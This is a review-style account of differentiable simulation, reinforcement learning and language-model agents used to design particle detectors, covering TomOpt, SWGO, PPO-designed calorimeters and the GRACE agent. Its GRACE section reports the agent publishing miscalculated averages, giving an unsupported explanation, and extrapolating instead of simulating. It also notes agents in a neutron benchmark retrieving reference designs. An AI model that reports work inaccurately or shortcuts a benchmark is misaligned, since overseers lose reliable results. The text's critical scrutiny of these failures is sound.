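MODE's first complete chain was for a much simpler detector, used in muon tomography. Muons from cosmic rays constantly pass through everything on the ground, and heavy materials deflect them more than light ones. Muon tomography uses these deflections to look inside closed objects. Work on TomOpt, a program for designing such detectors, began in April 2021.

Strong, Lagrange and colleagues (2023), in *TomOpt*, used a differentiable simulation to design a muon detector that measures the level of molten steel in a foundry ladle. Workers need to know the level to within a few centimetres, but a layer of slag on top prevents optical measurement. The detector has four flat panels above the ladle and four below, which record each muon's path in and out. The two paths give a point where the muon appears to have scattered, and the average height of these points rises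 with the level of the steel.

The program could move the panels and divide a fixed total area of 6 square metres among them. This creates the same kind of problem as the slab, since a muon either hits a panel or misses it, and a near miss gives no information about whether a larger panel would help. During the search, TomOpt therefore records every muon in every panel, but with precision and efficiency that fall off smoothly beyond the panel's edge. It sharpens the edges as the search proceeds and uses ordinary panels for the final evaluation.

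The team also had to choose what to minimise. The predicted levels were biased in a way that changed with the detector, but a simple correction could remove most of the bias afterwards. What mattered was whether different levels gave clearly different predictions, so the team minimised

(average spread of predictions at the same level) / (spread of the average predictions across levels).

Without the denominator, a detector that always gave the same answer would have received a perfect score.

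The starting design was deliberately poor, with panels centred over a corner of the ladle and only 1 centimetre apart. Its average error was 16 centimetres. Ten updates moved the panels towards the centre, spread them out vertically and reduced the error to 2.8 centimetres. This took about 30 minutes on a 2018 laptop. The team then centred the panels exactly by hand and used the program to refine their heights and sizes, which reduced the error to 2.5 centimetres.

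Most of that improvement reflects how bad the starting point was. Strong and colleagues also compared the result with two reference designs, one with panels in widely separated pairs and one with panels evenly spaced 10 centimetres apart. All three detectors performed similarly, though TomOpt's was slightly but consistently better. The reference designs were simple layouts that a physicist could draw in a few minutes, so the result is encouraging mainly because TomOpt needed little guidance to match them.

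The comparison also depends on TomOpt's simplified physics, which leaves out rare large deflections and energy loss and assumes that the muons' momentum is known exactly. Strong and colleagues argue that a model that gets the absolute performance wrong can still be useful for design if its gradients point in the right direction. They also acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation could have handled a problem of this size, and expect gradients to become necessary for detectors with perhaps a thousand or more adjustable parameters. *Optimization of a cosmic muon tomography scanner for cargo border control inspection* (2025) applies TomOpt to a larger machine.

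### Thousands of tanks

Designing the Southern Wide-Field Gamma-ray Observatory (SWGO) is a problem of that larger size. The observatory will use water tanks on a high plateau to detect gamma rays from space by the particle showers they start in the atmosphere. SWGO's physicists drew up reference layouts with between 3,805 and 8,371 tanks, typically about 6,000. With two coordinates per tank, a typical layout has about 12,000 parameters, so estimating one gradient by simulating a pair of designs for each parameter would take about 24,000 simulations.

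Low-energy showers leave few particles on the ground, so the tanks should be close together to catch as many as possible. But the most energetic gamma rays are so rare that the array should also cover the largest possible area. All the reference layouts are a compromise, with a dense core and a sparser outer zone.

Dorigo, Aehle and colleagues (2023), in *Toward the End-To-End Optimization of the SWGO Array Layout*, fitted smooth formulas to simulated showers instead of differentiating the shower simulation itself. The formulas give the density of particles at each point on the ground. Their program uses them to predict the counts in each tank, reconstructs the shower, and estimates how well the array can distinguish gamma rays from the far more numerous cosmic rays. The score includes the resulting precision on the gamma-ray flux, and the program moves every tank along the score's gradient.

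The formulas make the problem manageable, but Dorigo and colleagues also assumed that every tank detects and identifies every particle perfectly. They expect this to have little effect on which layout is best, but it could matter. Tightly packed tanks shield each other from particles that enter from the side and can be mistaken for muons, which are one of the main signs of a cosmic-ray shower. Spacing therefore affects identification as well as coverage, and a model with perfect tanks may undervalue a dense core.

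### Towards a whole collider detector

Elabd, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Parametric Simulation and Reconstruction Models in Parnassus*, made a fast simulation of an entire collider detector differentiable, including the reconstruction of particles. The simulation uses formulas to blur the particles' true momenta and energies and drops some particles at random, instead of following them through material. It has 62 adjustable parameters: 18 for the tracker's efficiency, 27 for its momentum measurement and 17 for the calorimeters.

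The program estimates the gradient for efficiency from the number of tracks in each region. If the efficiency is 90% and 900 tracks survive, the expected count rises by 900/0.9 = 1,000 tracks per unit of efficiency, or 10 tracks for each percentage point. This is a score-function estimate applied to counts. Elabd and colleagues fitted the parameters to CMS's full simulation, and the result matched it better than the standard hand-tuned settings did.

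The detector's geometry and magnetic field stayed fixed, so this was not a design study. The parameters describe how well a detector performs, but a designer needs to know which arrangement of sensors would achieve that performance. Such a program could still form the later part of a design chain if another program predicted the 62 parameters from a layout.

According to *ADoNIS* (2026), neutrino physicists also have differentiable simulations for their two most common technologies, liquid-argon chambers and optical detectors, and have used them for calibration and event reconstruction. *End-to-end Differentiable Calibration and Reconstruction for Optical Particle Detectors* (2026) describes one such program. Calibration is a good first use because the parameters start near their true values and physicists can check the fit against real data. *Detector Designs for Frontier Measurements in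 Neutrino and Collider Physics* (2025) comes closer to design, presenting a system for adjusting the crystal sizes and sensor positions of a future collider's calorimeter.

### Hadrons, thresholds and whole numbers

The differentiated shower programs cover only electrons, positrons and photons. Krupa and colleagues name hadronic physics and realistic geometry as the main remaining challenges. Hadron showers will probably be harder to differentiate because a few early nuclear collisions strongly affect how much of the energy produces a signal. As in the slab, the material's thickness affects whether and where those collisions happen, and pathwise derivatives miss that effect. The 5% error for electrons is therefore a poor guide to the error for pions. HepEmShow also has no magnetic field, so nobody can use it to design a spectrometer.

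Reconstruction software also introduces jumps. To suppress noise, it might ignore any calorimeter cell with less than 50 MeV. A cell with 49.9 MeV contributes nothing, and its pathwise derivative is zero even though a slightly thinner absorber would push it over the threshold. When the software groups cells into clusters, a tiny change in energy can also move a cell from one particle to another. A team can smooth these steps, as TomOpt does with the edges of its panels, but the search then optimises the detector for software that differs from what the experiment will run.

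As with surrogates, even correct gradients may lead only to a nearby optimum. Figalli and colleagues point out that detectors have far fewer parameters than large neural networks, and that detector scores lack the properties that often help gradient descent succeed in those networks. They also warn that noisy or biased gradients can quickly make a search unstable.

Discrete choices remain a problem. TomOpt can shrink or move a panel, but it can't add a ninth one above or below the ladle, because the number of panels is fixed during the search. Strong and colleagues suggest that, for larger detectors, Bayesian optimisation could first settle choices between categories, and gradients could then be used to refine the many continuous parameters.

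## Building a detector piece by piece with reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

TomOpt was limited to eight panels because the number of components had to be fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning removes this limit because a program, called the agent, adds components one at a time until the detector is complete or the budget runs out.

In *Physics Instrument Design with Reinforcement Learning* (December 2024), Shah Rukh Qasim, Patrick Owen and Nicola Serra of the University of Zurich used reinforcement learning to design a calorimeter and a spectrometer piece by piece. They came to this approach after working on SHiP's muon shield. In their 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Physics Instrument Design*, they describe Bayesian optimisation as effective for the shield but limited in flexibility and scale.

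Qasim and colleagues wanted a method that could find changes like two made to experiments at CERN, which they argue gradient methods could not have found. In the early 2000s, the LHCb experiment had to save money and removed the tracking stations at its magnet. Particles then scattered less, and the detector performed better. NA62, which studies rare kaon decays, added a small calorimeter at the far end of its apparatus after it had begun taking data, to help reject background. The argument is slightly too strong for LHCb, since a gradient search could in principle thin a station until nothing is left. It holds for NA62, because a search cannot tune a calorimeter that is missing from the template.

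### A design as a sequence of decisions

At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, which consists of a distance to the next component, chosen from a continuous range, and one of a few component types. The agent receives an immediate penalty for a forbidden placement. It receives the score S(D) only at the end, when the simulation can test the finished detector.

| | Calorimeter | Spectrometer |
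|---|---|---|
| Component | Sensor layer | Tracking station |
| Choice of type | Three sensor thicknesses | Grids from 500 × 500 to 1,000 × 1,000 pixels |
| Observation | Depth reached, budget used | Position reached, stations placed |
| Budget | 6.0 units of sensor | 6 million pixels |
| Penalty for crowding | −0.5 if layers are under 10 mm apart | −50 if stations are under 10 cm apart |
| Time to test one design | 0.02 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

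The agent observes only two numbers, not the layout it has built so far. This probably matters less than it seems, because each experiment has one budget and one score function. The agent therefore only has to learn one good sequence of placements, and it can usually tell from the two numbers how far along that sequence it is.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which after step t is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …,

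where each R is a reward or penalty and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Qasim and colleagues give γ as 0. Under this formula, the final score would then count only towards the last placement, and the agent could not learn where to put the first layers. It clearly did learn this, so the zero is probably a misprint.

### How the agent learns

The training method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It uses two neural networks. The policy network turns an observation into probabilities: a bell curve for the next distance and a probability for each type of component. The agent draws its action at random from these, so it builds a different detector each time. The value network forecasts the final score from the same observation. Training repeats four steps:

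1. Build a batch of detectors with the current policy and simulate them.
2. For each placement, subtract the forecast from the score the detector went on to receive. The difference is the advantage, A.
3. Adjust the policy so that placements with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
4. Update the forecasts, discard the batch and start again.

In step 3, PPO maximises the average of

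min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A],

where ρ is the new probability of the placement divided by the old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose the agent chose a thin sensor with a probability of 30%, and the detector scored better than the forecast. Raising the probability to 36% increases the objective, but raising it further brings no more benefit. This caution is useful because a single score covers dozens of placements, and a good detector can contain some badly placed layers. Over thousands of designs, the same bad placements also turn up in poor detectors, and their average advantage falls.

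Step 3 is closely related to the score-function estimate for the photon in the slab. The random decision here is where the agent puts the next layer, and the value network supplies the baseline. The program differentiates only the probabilities of the agent's choices, so the simulation can contain any number of jumps. The estimates are noisy, as they were for the photon, so PPO needs to try many designs.

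### Sensor layers in a calorimeter

For the first experiment, Qasim and colleagues simulated particle showers in a uniform block with Geant4 and stored the position of every energy deposit. They treated each sensor layer as a thin slice of the block whose signal was the energy deposited in it. Moving a layer changed only which deposits counted, so the team could test every design on the same stored showers. Each test began with a new calibration on 50,000 photons and charged pions.

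The three types of sensor cost 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20 units, apparently their thickness in millimetres. The budget of 6.0 therefore covers 50 of the thinnest layers or 30 of the thickest. The score is

S = −[max(0, e₅₀ − 8) + max(0, e₁₀₀ − 5) + max(0, h₅₀ − 25) + max(0, h₁₀₀ − 18)] / 10,

where e and h are the resolutions, in per cent, for electromagnetic and hadronic particles at 50 and 100 GeV. A design that reaches all four targets scores zero, and nothing can score higher. The team set the targets slightly beyond what it expected from a reasonable design. On this scale, placing two layers too close together costs as much as five percentage points of resolution.

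The reference design divides the calorimeter at a depth of about 22 radiation lengths, enough to contain most of an electromagnetic shower. It has the same number of layers on each side of this boundary, all 200 micrometres thick. Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues later published new figures for the same problem in *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (2026). In the table, smaller values are better.

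| Resolution | Reference, 2024 | Agent, 2024 | Reference, 2026 | Agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic, 50 GeV | 8.24% | 8.15% | 8.15% | 7.91% |
| Electromagnetic, 100 GeV | 5.94% | 5.83% | 5.96% | 5.65% |
| Hadronic, 50 GeV | 34.13% | 25.27% | 32.13% | 24.29% |
| Hadronic, 100 GeV | 24.48% | 17.79% | 25.19% | 18.07% |

The hadronic resolution improved by about a quarter in both sets of figures, far more than the statistical errors, which were about 2% of each value. The electromagnetic resolution was unchanged within those errors in the 2024 figures, but may have improved slightly at 100 GeV in the 2026 figures.

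The score function explains much of this pattern. In the 2024 figures, the reference design scores −1.68, and hadrons account for 93% of that shortfall. The agent's design scores −0.13, with hadronic resolutions almost exactly at the targets of 25% and 18%. The agent could not raise its score by improving the hadronic resolutions beyond those targets. Lower targets might have produced a better calorimeter for hadrons, or a worse one for electrons and photons.

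The agent learned to produce good designs within 100,000 attempts. Its early calorimeters used only part of the budget. Later ones used more of it and had layers close together at the front and farther apart behind. A physicist would recognise this arrangement, because electromagnetic showers are short and need frequent sampling near the front, while hadronic showers extend much deeper. The agent also mixed sensor thicknesses, which let it fit more layers within the budget.

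It is less clear why the hadronic resolution improved so much. Qasim and colleagues say they expected this because hadronic showers are more complex and require more careful placement of the layers, but this explanation does not identify which feature of the layout helped.

### Tracking stations around a magnet

In the second experiment, a magnet one metre long with a field of 1 tesla stands in the middle of the apparatus, with ten metres of space on each side. It bends the path of a 10 GeV particle by about 30 milliradians and that of a 100 GeV particle by 3. The software fits a straight line to the measurements on each side and computes the momentum from the angle θ between the lines:

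p = 0.3 / [2 sin(θ/2)].

Each side needs at least three stations. A design without them receives −400 points plus 20 for every correctly placed station, up to six. This gives the agent some guidance even when the detector can't yet measure momentum. Once it has enough stations, the score is the sum of

S₁₀ = −3 [95 − min(eff₁₀, 95) + max(res₁₀, 3) − 3]

and the same expression for 100 GeV, with a resolution target of 8% instead of 3%. The efficiency, eff, is the percentage of particles whose measured momentum lies between half and twice the true value. Falling below 95% costs three points per percentage point, and efficiency above 95% earns nothing extra.

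Ten background particles accompany each test particle, so the software may join hits from different particles into one track, which can lower efficiency. The software starts at a hit in the first station, tries a line to every hit in the second, adds the nearest hit in each later station, and keeps the line that fits best. Each test used 120,000 events with 1.32 million particles in all.

| | Three equally spaced stations per side | Four equally spaced stations per side | Agent's design |
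|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 10 GeV | 89.1% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Momentum resolution, 10 GeV | 6.48% | 5.97% | 3.74% |
| Efficiency, 100 GeV | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Momentum resolution, 100 GeV | 13.83% | 13.15% | 7.87% |

The agent's design improved momentum resolution over the better reference by 37% at 10 GeV and 40% at 100 GeV. The score rose from about −28 to −2.

Some of the best layouts spread the stations over less than the full ten metres. A wider spread measures a particle's direction more precisely, but scattering in each station shifts the particle's position by an amount that grows with distance. At 10 GeV, a silicon sensor 200 micrometres thick deflects a particle by about 0.05 milliradians, which shifts it by half a millimetre after ten metres. LHCb's designers faced the same trade-off when they removed stations, and the agent found a balance without a programmed rule.

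The efficiencies are probably too high. In the simulation, the software is given the test particle's correct hit in the first station on each side of the magnet. In a real experiment it would have to identify these hits itself and might make more mistakes. The software had the same information for the reference designs, so this does not obviously favour the agent, but the best layout could be different without it.

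### How strong the reference designs were

Equally spaced stations are a sensible first sketch, and Qasim and colleagues do not report tuning any of the reference designs. Zoccheddu and colleagues describe both problems as "intentionally simplified". The results show that the agent beats a simple human layout in a simple simulation, but they give little indication of how it would do against an experienced design team.

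It's also uncertain whether the costs were equal. The agent had a fixed budget, but the paper does not give the number of layers in the reference calorimeter or pixels in the reference stations. Six stations of the finest type would use exactly 6 million pixels, so the three-station reference may have used the whole budget, or only a quarter of it if its stations were the coarsest type.

All the calorimeter designs use the same block, so they contain the same amount of material. In the spectrometer, extra stations add silicon, but the simulation includes the scattering they cause.

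Thinner sensors could explain part of the hadronic gain by allowing more layers. If the reference spent the full budget on layers 200 micrometres thick, it had 30 of them. Fifty layers of the thinnest type would fit the same budget and, by the √(t/f) rule for sampling calorimeters, could reduce the sampling error by up to 23%, even with equal spacing. The actual effect is probably smaller, because more layers cannot correct some of the fluctuations in hadronic showers. A reference with 50 equally spaced thin layers would separate the benefit of more layers from the benefit of better positions. The budget also counts only sensor thickness, but every additional layer in a real calorimeter needs electronics and cooling, which don't become cheaper when the sensor is thinner.

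Zoccheddu and colleagues provide a stronger comparison. They had language models propose layouts for the same two problems, then used a conventional optimiser to adjust the positions. On the calorimeter, the best combination reached hadronic resolutions of 25.1% and 18.1%, compared with 24.3% and 18.1% for the reinforcement-learning agent. The difference at 50 GeV is about as large as its statistical error, so the two methods performed practically equally. On the spectrometer, the agent was clearly better at 10 GeV, with a resolution of 3.49% compared with 3.74%, but had almost no advantage at 100 GeV.

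### What the training consumed

Testing 100,000 calorimeters at 0.02 seconds each takes a little over half an hour on one graphics processor. This does not include the time spent on the original Geant4 simulation or on updating the neural networks. The same number of spectrometers would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

These times depend on very fast simulations. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026), a survey from November, a full Geant4 simulation of one candidate detector typically takes hours to days of processor time. Even at 7 core-hours per design, as in the ECCE tracker search, 100,000 designs would need 700,000 core-hours, 70 times as many as that search used. Storing showers for reuse, as in the calorimeter experiment, works only if moving a component leaves the showers unchanged, and a silicon layer between lead plates would alter them.

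Qasim and colleagues say they chose PPO for convenience and that it is inefficient because it discards old designs whenever the policy changes. They propose methods that reuse past results. They also suggest testing poor designs less thoroughly. If a muon shield lets several of the first few hundred muons through, it can't achieve a millionfold reduction, and the program can drop it at once. Neural surrogates could speed up the remaining tests, but their errors could mislead the agent.

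Another option is temporal-difference learning, which updates the forecast after each placement instead of waiting for the finished detector. Figalli and colleagues consider it especially important when simulations require a lot of computation. The 2024 experiments did not use it, to keep the training simple.

### One agent for many budgets

Training an agent produces a policy that could build detectors under new conditions, rather than just a single design. The 2024 experiments made little use of this. Each agent learned to spend one fixed budget and would have needed retraining if the funding changed.

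Zoccheddu, also at Zurich, extended the calorimeter experiment to varying budgets. *Learning to Design Physics Instruments for Varying Budgets with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoccheddu, 2025) describes an early version, and *Resource-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Calorimeter Design* (Zoccheddu, 2026), a talk given in Liverpool in March, describes a fuller one. Before each design, the program draws a random budget from a fixed range, scales it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds it to the agent's observation. The agent then learns one policy for the whole range.

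In *Learning to Design Physics Instruments for Varying Budget with Reinforcement Learning*, a poster from the same workshop, Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues report that both electromagnetic and hadronic resolution improve steadily as the budget grows. The best design used a budget of 7.96, compared with 6.0 in the 2024 experiment, though the units may differ. The curve of resolution against budget is useful because it lets a committee see how much performance it would lose by cutting the budget. Its accuracy depends on whether the shared policy is as good at each budget as an agent trained for that budget alone. Training separate agents at three or four budgets would test this.

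Anzalone considers reinforcement learning most useful for repeated tasks with a fast simulator, because the effort of training is then spread over many uses. A detector that physicists design once, with a slow simulation, is nearly the opposite. Varying the budget brings the problem closer to the kind that suits reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning has also worked where people had already fixed the layout. In the neighbouring field of neutron instruments, Ding and Do (2026) used it in *NeutronGym* to train a language model to set instrument parameters. In one family of problems, the share of new cases the model solved rose from 11% to 77%. A classical optimiser with the same number of simulations solved 81%, which was not significantly different, but to do so it needed the formulas governing the instrument, while the language model learned from the reward alone.

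### The argument with gradient methods

Qasim, Owen and Serra present reinforcement learning as an alternative to gradient methods for three reasons: it explores more widely, it does not need a fixed list of parameters, and it works with any simulation that returns a score. The third reason is the best supported, because the agent learned from the spectrometer score even though that score has plateaus and sudden jumps when stations are missing.

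The claim about exploration needs more evidence. Because the agent draws its actions at random, it can try distant layouts that a small gradient step would not reach. But PPO also follows a gradient, that of the average score with respect to the policy, and it can settle on a mediocre policy once the probabilities become concentrated. The 2024 paper reports one trained design for each experiment. Several training runs from different starting points would show whether the agent reliably finds equally good detectors. Figalli and colleagues, who include all three Zurich physicists, say the designs found this way would often be hard to reach with gradients, but nobody has published a gradient search on the same two problems to confirm it.

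Gradient methods have also become more flexible. Qasim and colleagues wrote that neither gradients nor Bayesian optimisation could choose materials or the number of layers. Two months later, Schmidt and colleagues used gradients to choose between materials by adjusting the probability of each option. They note that a similar encoding could represent whether a whole sub-detector is present. People would still have to list every possible component, whereas an agent can keep adding layers until the budget or space runs out.

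Evolutionary algorithms can also add and remove parts, as one did in the 2025 neutrino-antenna search. Anzalone describes a comparison in string theory, where physicists search enormous numbers of discrete models. A genetic algorithm and reinforcement learning performed similarly there and had partly complementary strengths. A genetic algorithm that can vary the number of layers would therefore be an obvious competitor to reinforcement learning on the calorimeter problem.

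The two camps have since moved closer together. Qasim and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose the layout and gradients could then refine it. Dorigo and colleagues, now including Qasim and Serra, extended the SWGO search in their 2026 study of codesign. In the new version, water tanks can appear or disappear while gradient descent moves the others. The program also varies the number of counting rooms and the number of tanks that must register a particle before the array records an event.

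When the number of tanks can vary, the score has to account for cost, because otherwise more tanks would nearly always be better. Dorigo and colleagues price each tank at about $8,650 for typical timing and counting precision, and add the cost of land, fencing, cables and counting rooms. The score falls sharply when the total exceeds the budget. They call their formula for tank prices "very rough and arbitrary", but the price it gives rises with precision, as real prices do.

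Anzalone still describes combining an agent for discrete choices with gradients for continuous ones as unexplored in detector design. Another proposal in the survey is to give each sub-detector its own agent and make the agents share a material budget, much as groups within a collaboration negotiate. Figalli and colleagues say the 2024 work included joint layouts of trackers and calorimeters, but its spectrometer had no calorimeter. Designing the two jointly would require simulating them together.

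## Language-model agents that propose detector changes, 2026

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no knowledge of physics and must learn by trial and error where a calorimeter needs its sensors. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has already learned from textbooks and papers that explain this. In 2026 several groups tried to use that knowledge in detector design. Some connected a language model to simulation software, creating a system that physicists also call an agent. The model could write a detector description, simulate the detector, receive the results as text and select the next design to test.

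The earlier methods needed people to specify the permitted choices and the score function before the search began. A language-model agent can start from a paragraph of English or a published paper and propose a change that nobody listed in advance. But the agent may be imprecise in choosing what to measure, and the model's training data may already include what physicists did to the real detector.

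### How GRACE works

The most ambitious example is GRACE, which Hill and Ryoo (2026) introduced in *GRACE* in January. It works in a loop:

1. A language model extracts the task from a prompt or paper, including the goal, the constraints and one of three basic shapes: a box, a cylinder or a set of towers pointing at the collision.
2. The model writes a plan, with 15 to 20 steps in the published examples, such as building a baseline and comparing materials.
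3. GRACE turns each proposed design into a geometry file and simulates it.
4. A checking module compares the results with textbook physics. For example, a detector can't record more photons than the particles produced.
5. The model decides whether to change the design, use a more accurate simulation or rewrite the plan.

GRACE has four levels of simulation. The simplest applies formulas for the detector's response and takes 1 relative unit of computation. Simulation with heavier reconstruction takes 5 units, full Geant4 takes 50, and Geant4 with individual photons of light takes 500. Screening 100 designs with formulas and checking the best three in full Geant4 would therefore take 250 units, compared with 5,000 for running all 100 in full Geant4. The published examples do not demonstrate this saving, because they ran mainly at the two most computationally intensive levels. The language model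 chooses the level based on what the task requires, without calculating which simulation justifies its computation.

Hill and Ryoo say that GRACE compares designs with "physics-motivated utility functions", but give no formula for one. In the examples, the model picks measures such as energy resolution or light yield, often ones suggested in the prompt. GRACE therefore has no fixed score function S(D), and it does not consider cost when proposing designs.

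For each run, GRACE stores the software versions, settings and random seeds so that others can repeat it. GRACE also logs observations, decisions and anomalies. These records show which simulations led to a proposal, but not what the language model had learned before the run.

### A calorimeter and a muon detector

Hill and Ryoo tested GRACE on two written prompts and two published experiments. One prompt asked for a calorimeter for electrons of 0.5 to 10 GeV. GRACE simulated solid crystal blocks of bismuth germanate (BGO), caesium iodide and lead tungstate, with 5,000 electrons at each of three energies. It then divided the lead tungstate into towers. In the table, smaller values are better, and the last column is the plain average of the three resolutions.

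| Design | 0.5 GeV | 2 GeV | 5 GeV | Published average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGO block | 2.63% | 2.17% | 2.20% | 2.20% | 2.33% |
| Caesium iodide block | 3.12% | 1.95% | 1.35% | 2.25% | 2.14% |
| Lead tungstate block | 3.30% | 1.49% | 0.95% | 2.26% | 1.91% |
| Lead tungstate towers | 1.68% | 1.16% | 1.31% | 1.38% | 1.38% |

The paper reports that the towers improved the average resolution by 38.7%. The recalculated averages give a gain of 28%. At 5 GeV, the towers are 38% worse than the block, which matters because the prompt's range extends to 10 GeV.

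Hill and Ryoo point out that CMS also chose lead tungstate in a projective arrangement. But the prompt had included this design as a real-world example, so the agreement is weak evidence of design skill.

The other prompt was for a detector that identifies muons by stopping pions in iron. GRACE thickened each of four iron layers from 20 to 30 centimetres, and the pion rejection factor rose from 1.7 to 12.8. An improvement of roughly this size is plausible because the extra 40 centimetres of iron reduce the share of pions that cross without a nuclear collision to about one-eleventh.

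Other results look wrong. In the thinner design, muons deposited 62 MeV (million electronvolts) at an energy of 5 GeV and 623 MeV at 50 GeV. Energy loss by ionisation changes far less than tenfold over that range, so the simulation or the analysis probably contains an error. A cylindrical detector with the same amount of iron had a pion rejection factor of 4.1, more than twice that of the flat one, and its pion measurements had an abnormally large spread. GRACE noted the spread but did not investigate it.

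All 42 tool calls in the two tasks succeeded, which shows that the programs ran but not that their results were right. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers freeze the key measures before a search, trace every number to executed code, and have a separate agent verify results without access to the first agent's reasoning. A check of this kind would probably have caught the wrong averages.

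### DarkSide-50 and ProtoDUNE-SP

The historical tests used two detectors filled with liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle deposits energy in it. DarkSide-50 searched for dark matter, and ProtoDUNE-SP was a prototype for DUNE, a large neutrino experiment in the United States. For each detector, Hill and Ryoo gave GRACE a published paper and told it to extract the design but not the measured performance. GRACE then had to simulate the detector and propose improvements.

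| | DarkSide-50 | ProtoDUNE-SP |
|---|---|---|
| Light sensors in the real detector | 38 photomultiplier tubes | Light guides and light traps |
| Baseline in GRACE | 75 photomultiplier tubes | 75 photomultiplier tubes |
| Measured light yield, photoelectrons per MeV | About 8,000 | 1.9 |
| Simulated light yield, photoelectrons per MeV | 1,479 | 653 |
| GRACE's main proposal | 100 tubes | 100 tubes and a wavelength-shifting coating |
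| Predicted gain in light | 205% at 5 MeV | 33% |
| What physicists did next | Over 8,200 silicon sensor modules covering 21 m² | Improved light traps with silicon sensors |

Neither baseline matches the real detector. GRACE gave DarkSide-50 about twice as many tubes as it has, yet the simulation produced less than a fifth of the measured light. For ProtoDUNE-SP, the simulated yield is about 340 times the measured one. Hill and Ryoo report that GRACE had to regenerate the ProtoDUNE geometry several times because it kept using generic defaults. GRACE gave both detectors 75 tubes even though they are very different, which suggests that a default may have remained.

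The prediction that DarkSide-50 would collect three times as much light with a third more tubes is also hard to believe, because light collection should rise by only about a third. Elsewhere the paper gives light collection as three times the 50-tube value with 75 tubes and four times with 100, so going from 75 to 100 would add only 33%. The simulation also located low-energy events to about 1 millimetre but high-energy ones only to 51 millimetres, although more light should normally help. The explanation in GRACE's automatic report was "increased event complexity", which Hill and Ryoo call unsatisfying.

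GRACE never fully simulated its improved design for ProtoDUNE-SP. It scaled the baseline light yield in proportion to the number of tubes, which rose from 75 to 100. Hill and Ryoo take the matching 33% gains in tubes and light as evidence that sensor area limited the original detector. This is circular, because the prediction assumed that light rises in proportion to sensor area. GRACE also proposed placing 90 tubes near corners and edges for a more even response, again without a full simulation.

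GRACE's proposals matched the general direction of the real upgrades, since both collaborations wanted to collect more light. But DarkSide's successor, DarkSide-20k, replaced photomultipliers with silicon sensors, partly because silicon is less radioactive and works better in the cold. DUNE adopted a light trap with a wavelength-shifting bar and studied adding xenon to the argon. GRACE proposed none of these changes. Hill and Ryoo acknowledge that its suggestions follow well-understood principles and that they have shown no cases where its proposals diverge from the real upgrades.

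### Invention or recall

Even close agreement with the real upgrades would not show that GRACE had worked them out itself. The DarkSide-50 paper dates from 2018, and physicists published a design for DarkSide-20k the same year. GRACE's language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, may well have learned about that design in training.

Hill and Ryoo used one control against hindsight, a "fair-date" rule. When GRACE extracts a design from a paper, it must use only knowledge available when the paper was published. The rule can keep later documents out of the prompt, but it can't remove later knowledge the model learned in training. An instruction to ignore that knowledge is hard to enforce because the knowledge can still influence which ideas seem promising.

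A more basic problem is that the DarkSide-50 prompt included the instruction to "optimize PMT coverage for better light collection", where PMT means photomultiplier tube. GRACE's main finding was that more coverage collects more light. The ProtoDUNE prompt mentioned both tube coverage and the wavelength-shifting coating, and GRACE proposed more tube coverage and a specification for the coating. Because the prompts already mentioned these features, GRACE may not have needed to recall them from its training.

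Later papers have repeated the result without this qualification. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues write in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) that GRACE can use baseline simulation inputs alone to identify directions consistent with known upgrade priorities. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) credits GRACE with autonomously optimising all four detectors.

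An agent is also likely to agree with the collaboration by chance. Suppose there are ten obvious ways to improve a detector and the collaboration later adopts five. An agent that picks two of the ten at random has a 78% chance of naming at least one of the five.

*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training data shape proposals. Charles Young of the SLAC laboratory in California asked Claude Opus 4, which had no simulator or web access, to propose complete detectors for a planned electron–positron collider at CERN. Its first concept separated the innermost sensors from the next tracking layers, as LHC experiments do because of radiation. Radiation at the new collider will be much lower, so one type of sensor can serve both regions. The model also proposed a liquid-argon calorimeter, which Young attributes to the technology's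 prominence in ATLAS.

Young then questioned each choice, and the main concept changed in six places. When asked about the thickness of the vessel that keeps the argon cold, the model switched to lead tungstate crystals, because material in front of the calorimeter would cancel the argon's advantage. After another question, it moved the magnet inside the hadron calorimeter, which it estimated would cut the magnet's cost about fourfold. The model could work out these consequences, but only after a physicist pointed to the problem. The revised concept may not be better, because nobody has simulated either version and Young notes that the model tends to defer.

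Research on neutron instruments, a neighbouring field, has better controls. In a pilot audit, Ding and Do found that agents had retrieved the reference design with ordinary tools in 4 of 7 runs. Their benchmark therefore blocks access to such files and tests what each model can write from memory. It includes two instruments whose files they never released, and altered versions of known instruments for which the original design fails. The best of seven models passed 7 of 16 tasks and rebuilt 5 of the 12 published instruments from their specifications. No model reached the target on the task of improving an existing design.

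A similar test could settle the question for particle detectors. Before choosing an upgrade, a collaboration could give an agent its current design, seal the agent's proposals, and later compare them with the upgrade it chose. The same language model should also make proposals without a simulator, because if those are equally good, the simulations added little.

Researchers could also change the problem so that the well-known upgrade makes the detector worse. For example, in a dark-matter detector whose main background comes from radioactivity in the light sensors, adding sensors could reduce the sensitivity. An agent that still recommended more sensors would be relying on the familiar design rather than on its simulations.

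### Simpler problems and a stronger model

Zoccheddu and colleagues avoided the problem of historical upgrades by using the simplified calorimeter and spectrometer from the reinforcement-learning study. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. At each step, the model received the rules and summaries of the best designs so far, then proposed a complete new layout. Ordinary software corrected rule violations, such as overlapping layers, before the simulation.

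Of the models working alone, Gemini designed the best calorimeter. Within 350 proposals, it reached hadronic resolutions of 26.6% at 50 GeV and 20.1% at 100 GeV. It achieved about 70% of the reinforcement-learning agent's improvement over equal spacing, with far fewer simulations.

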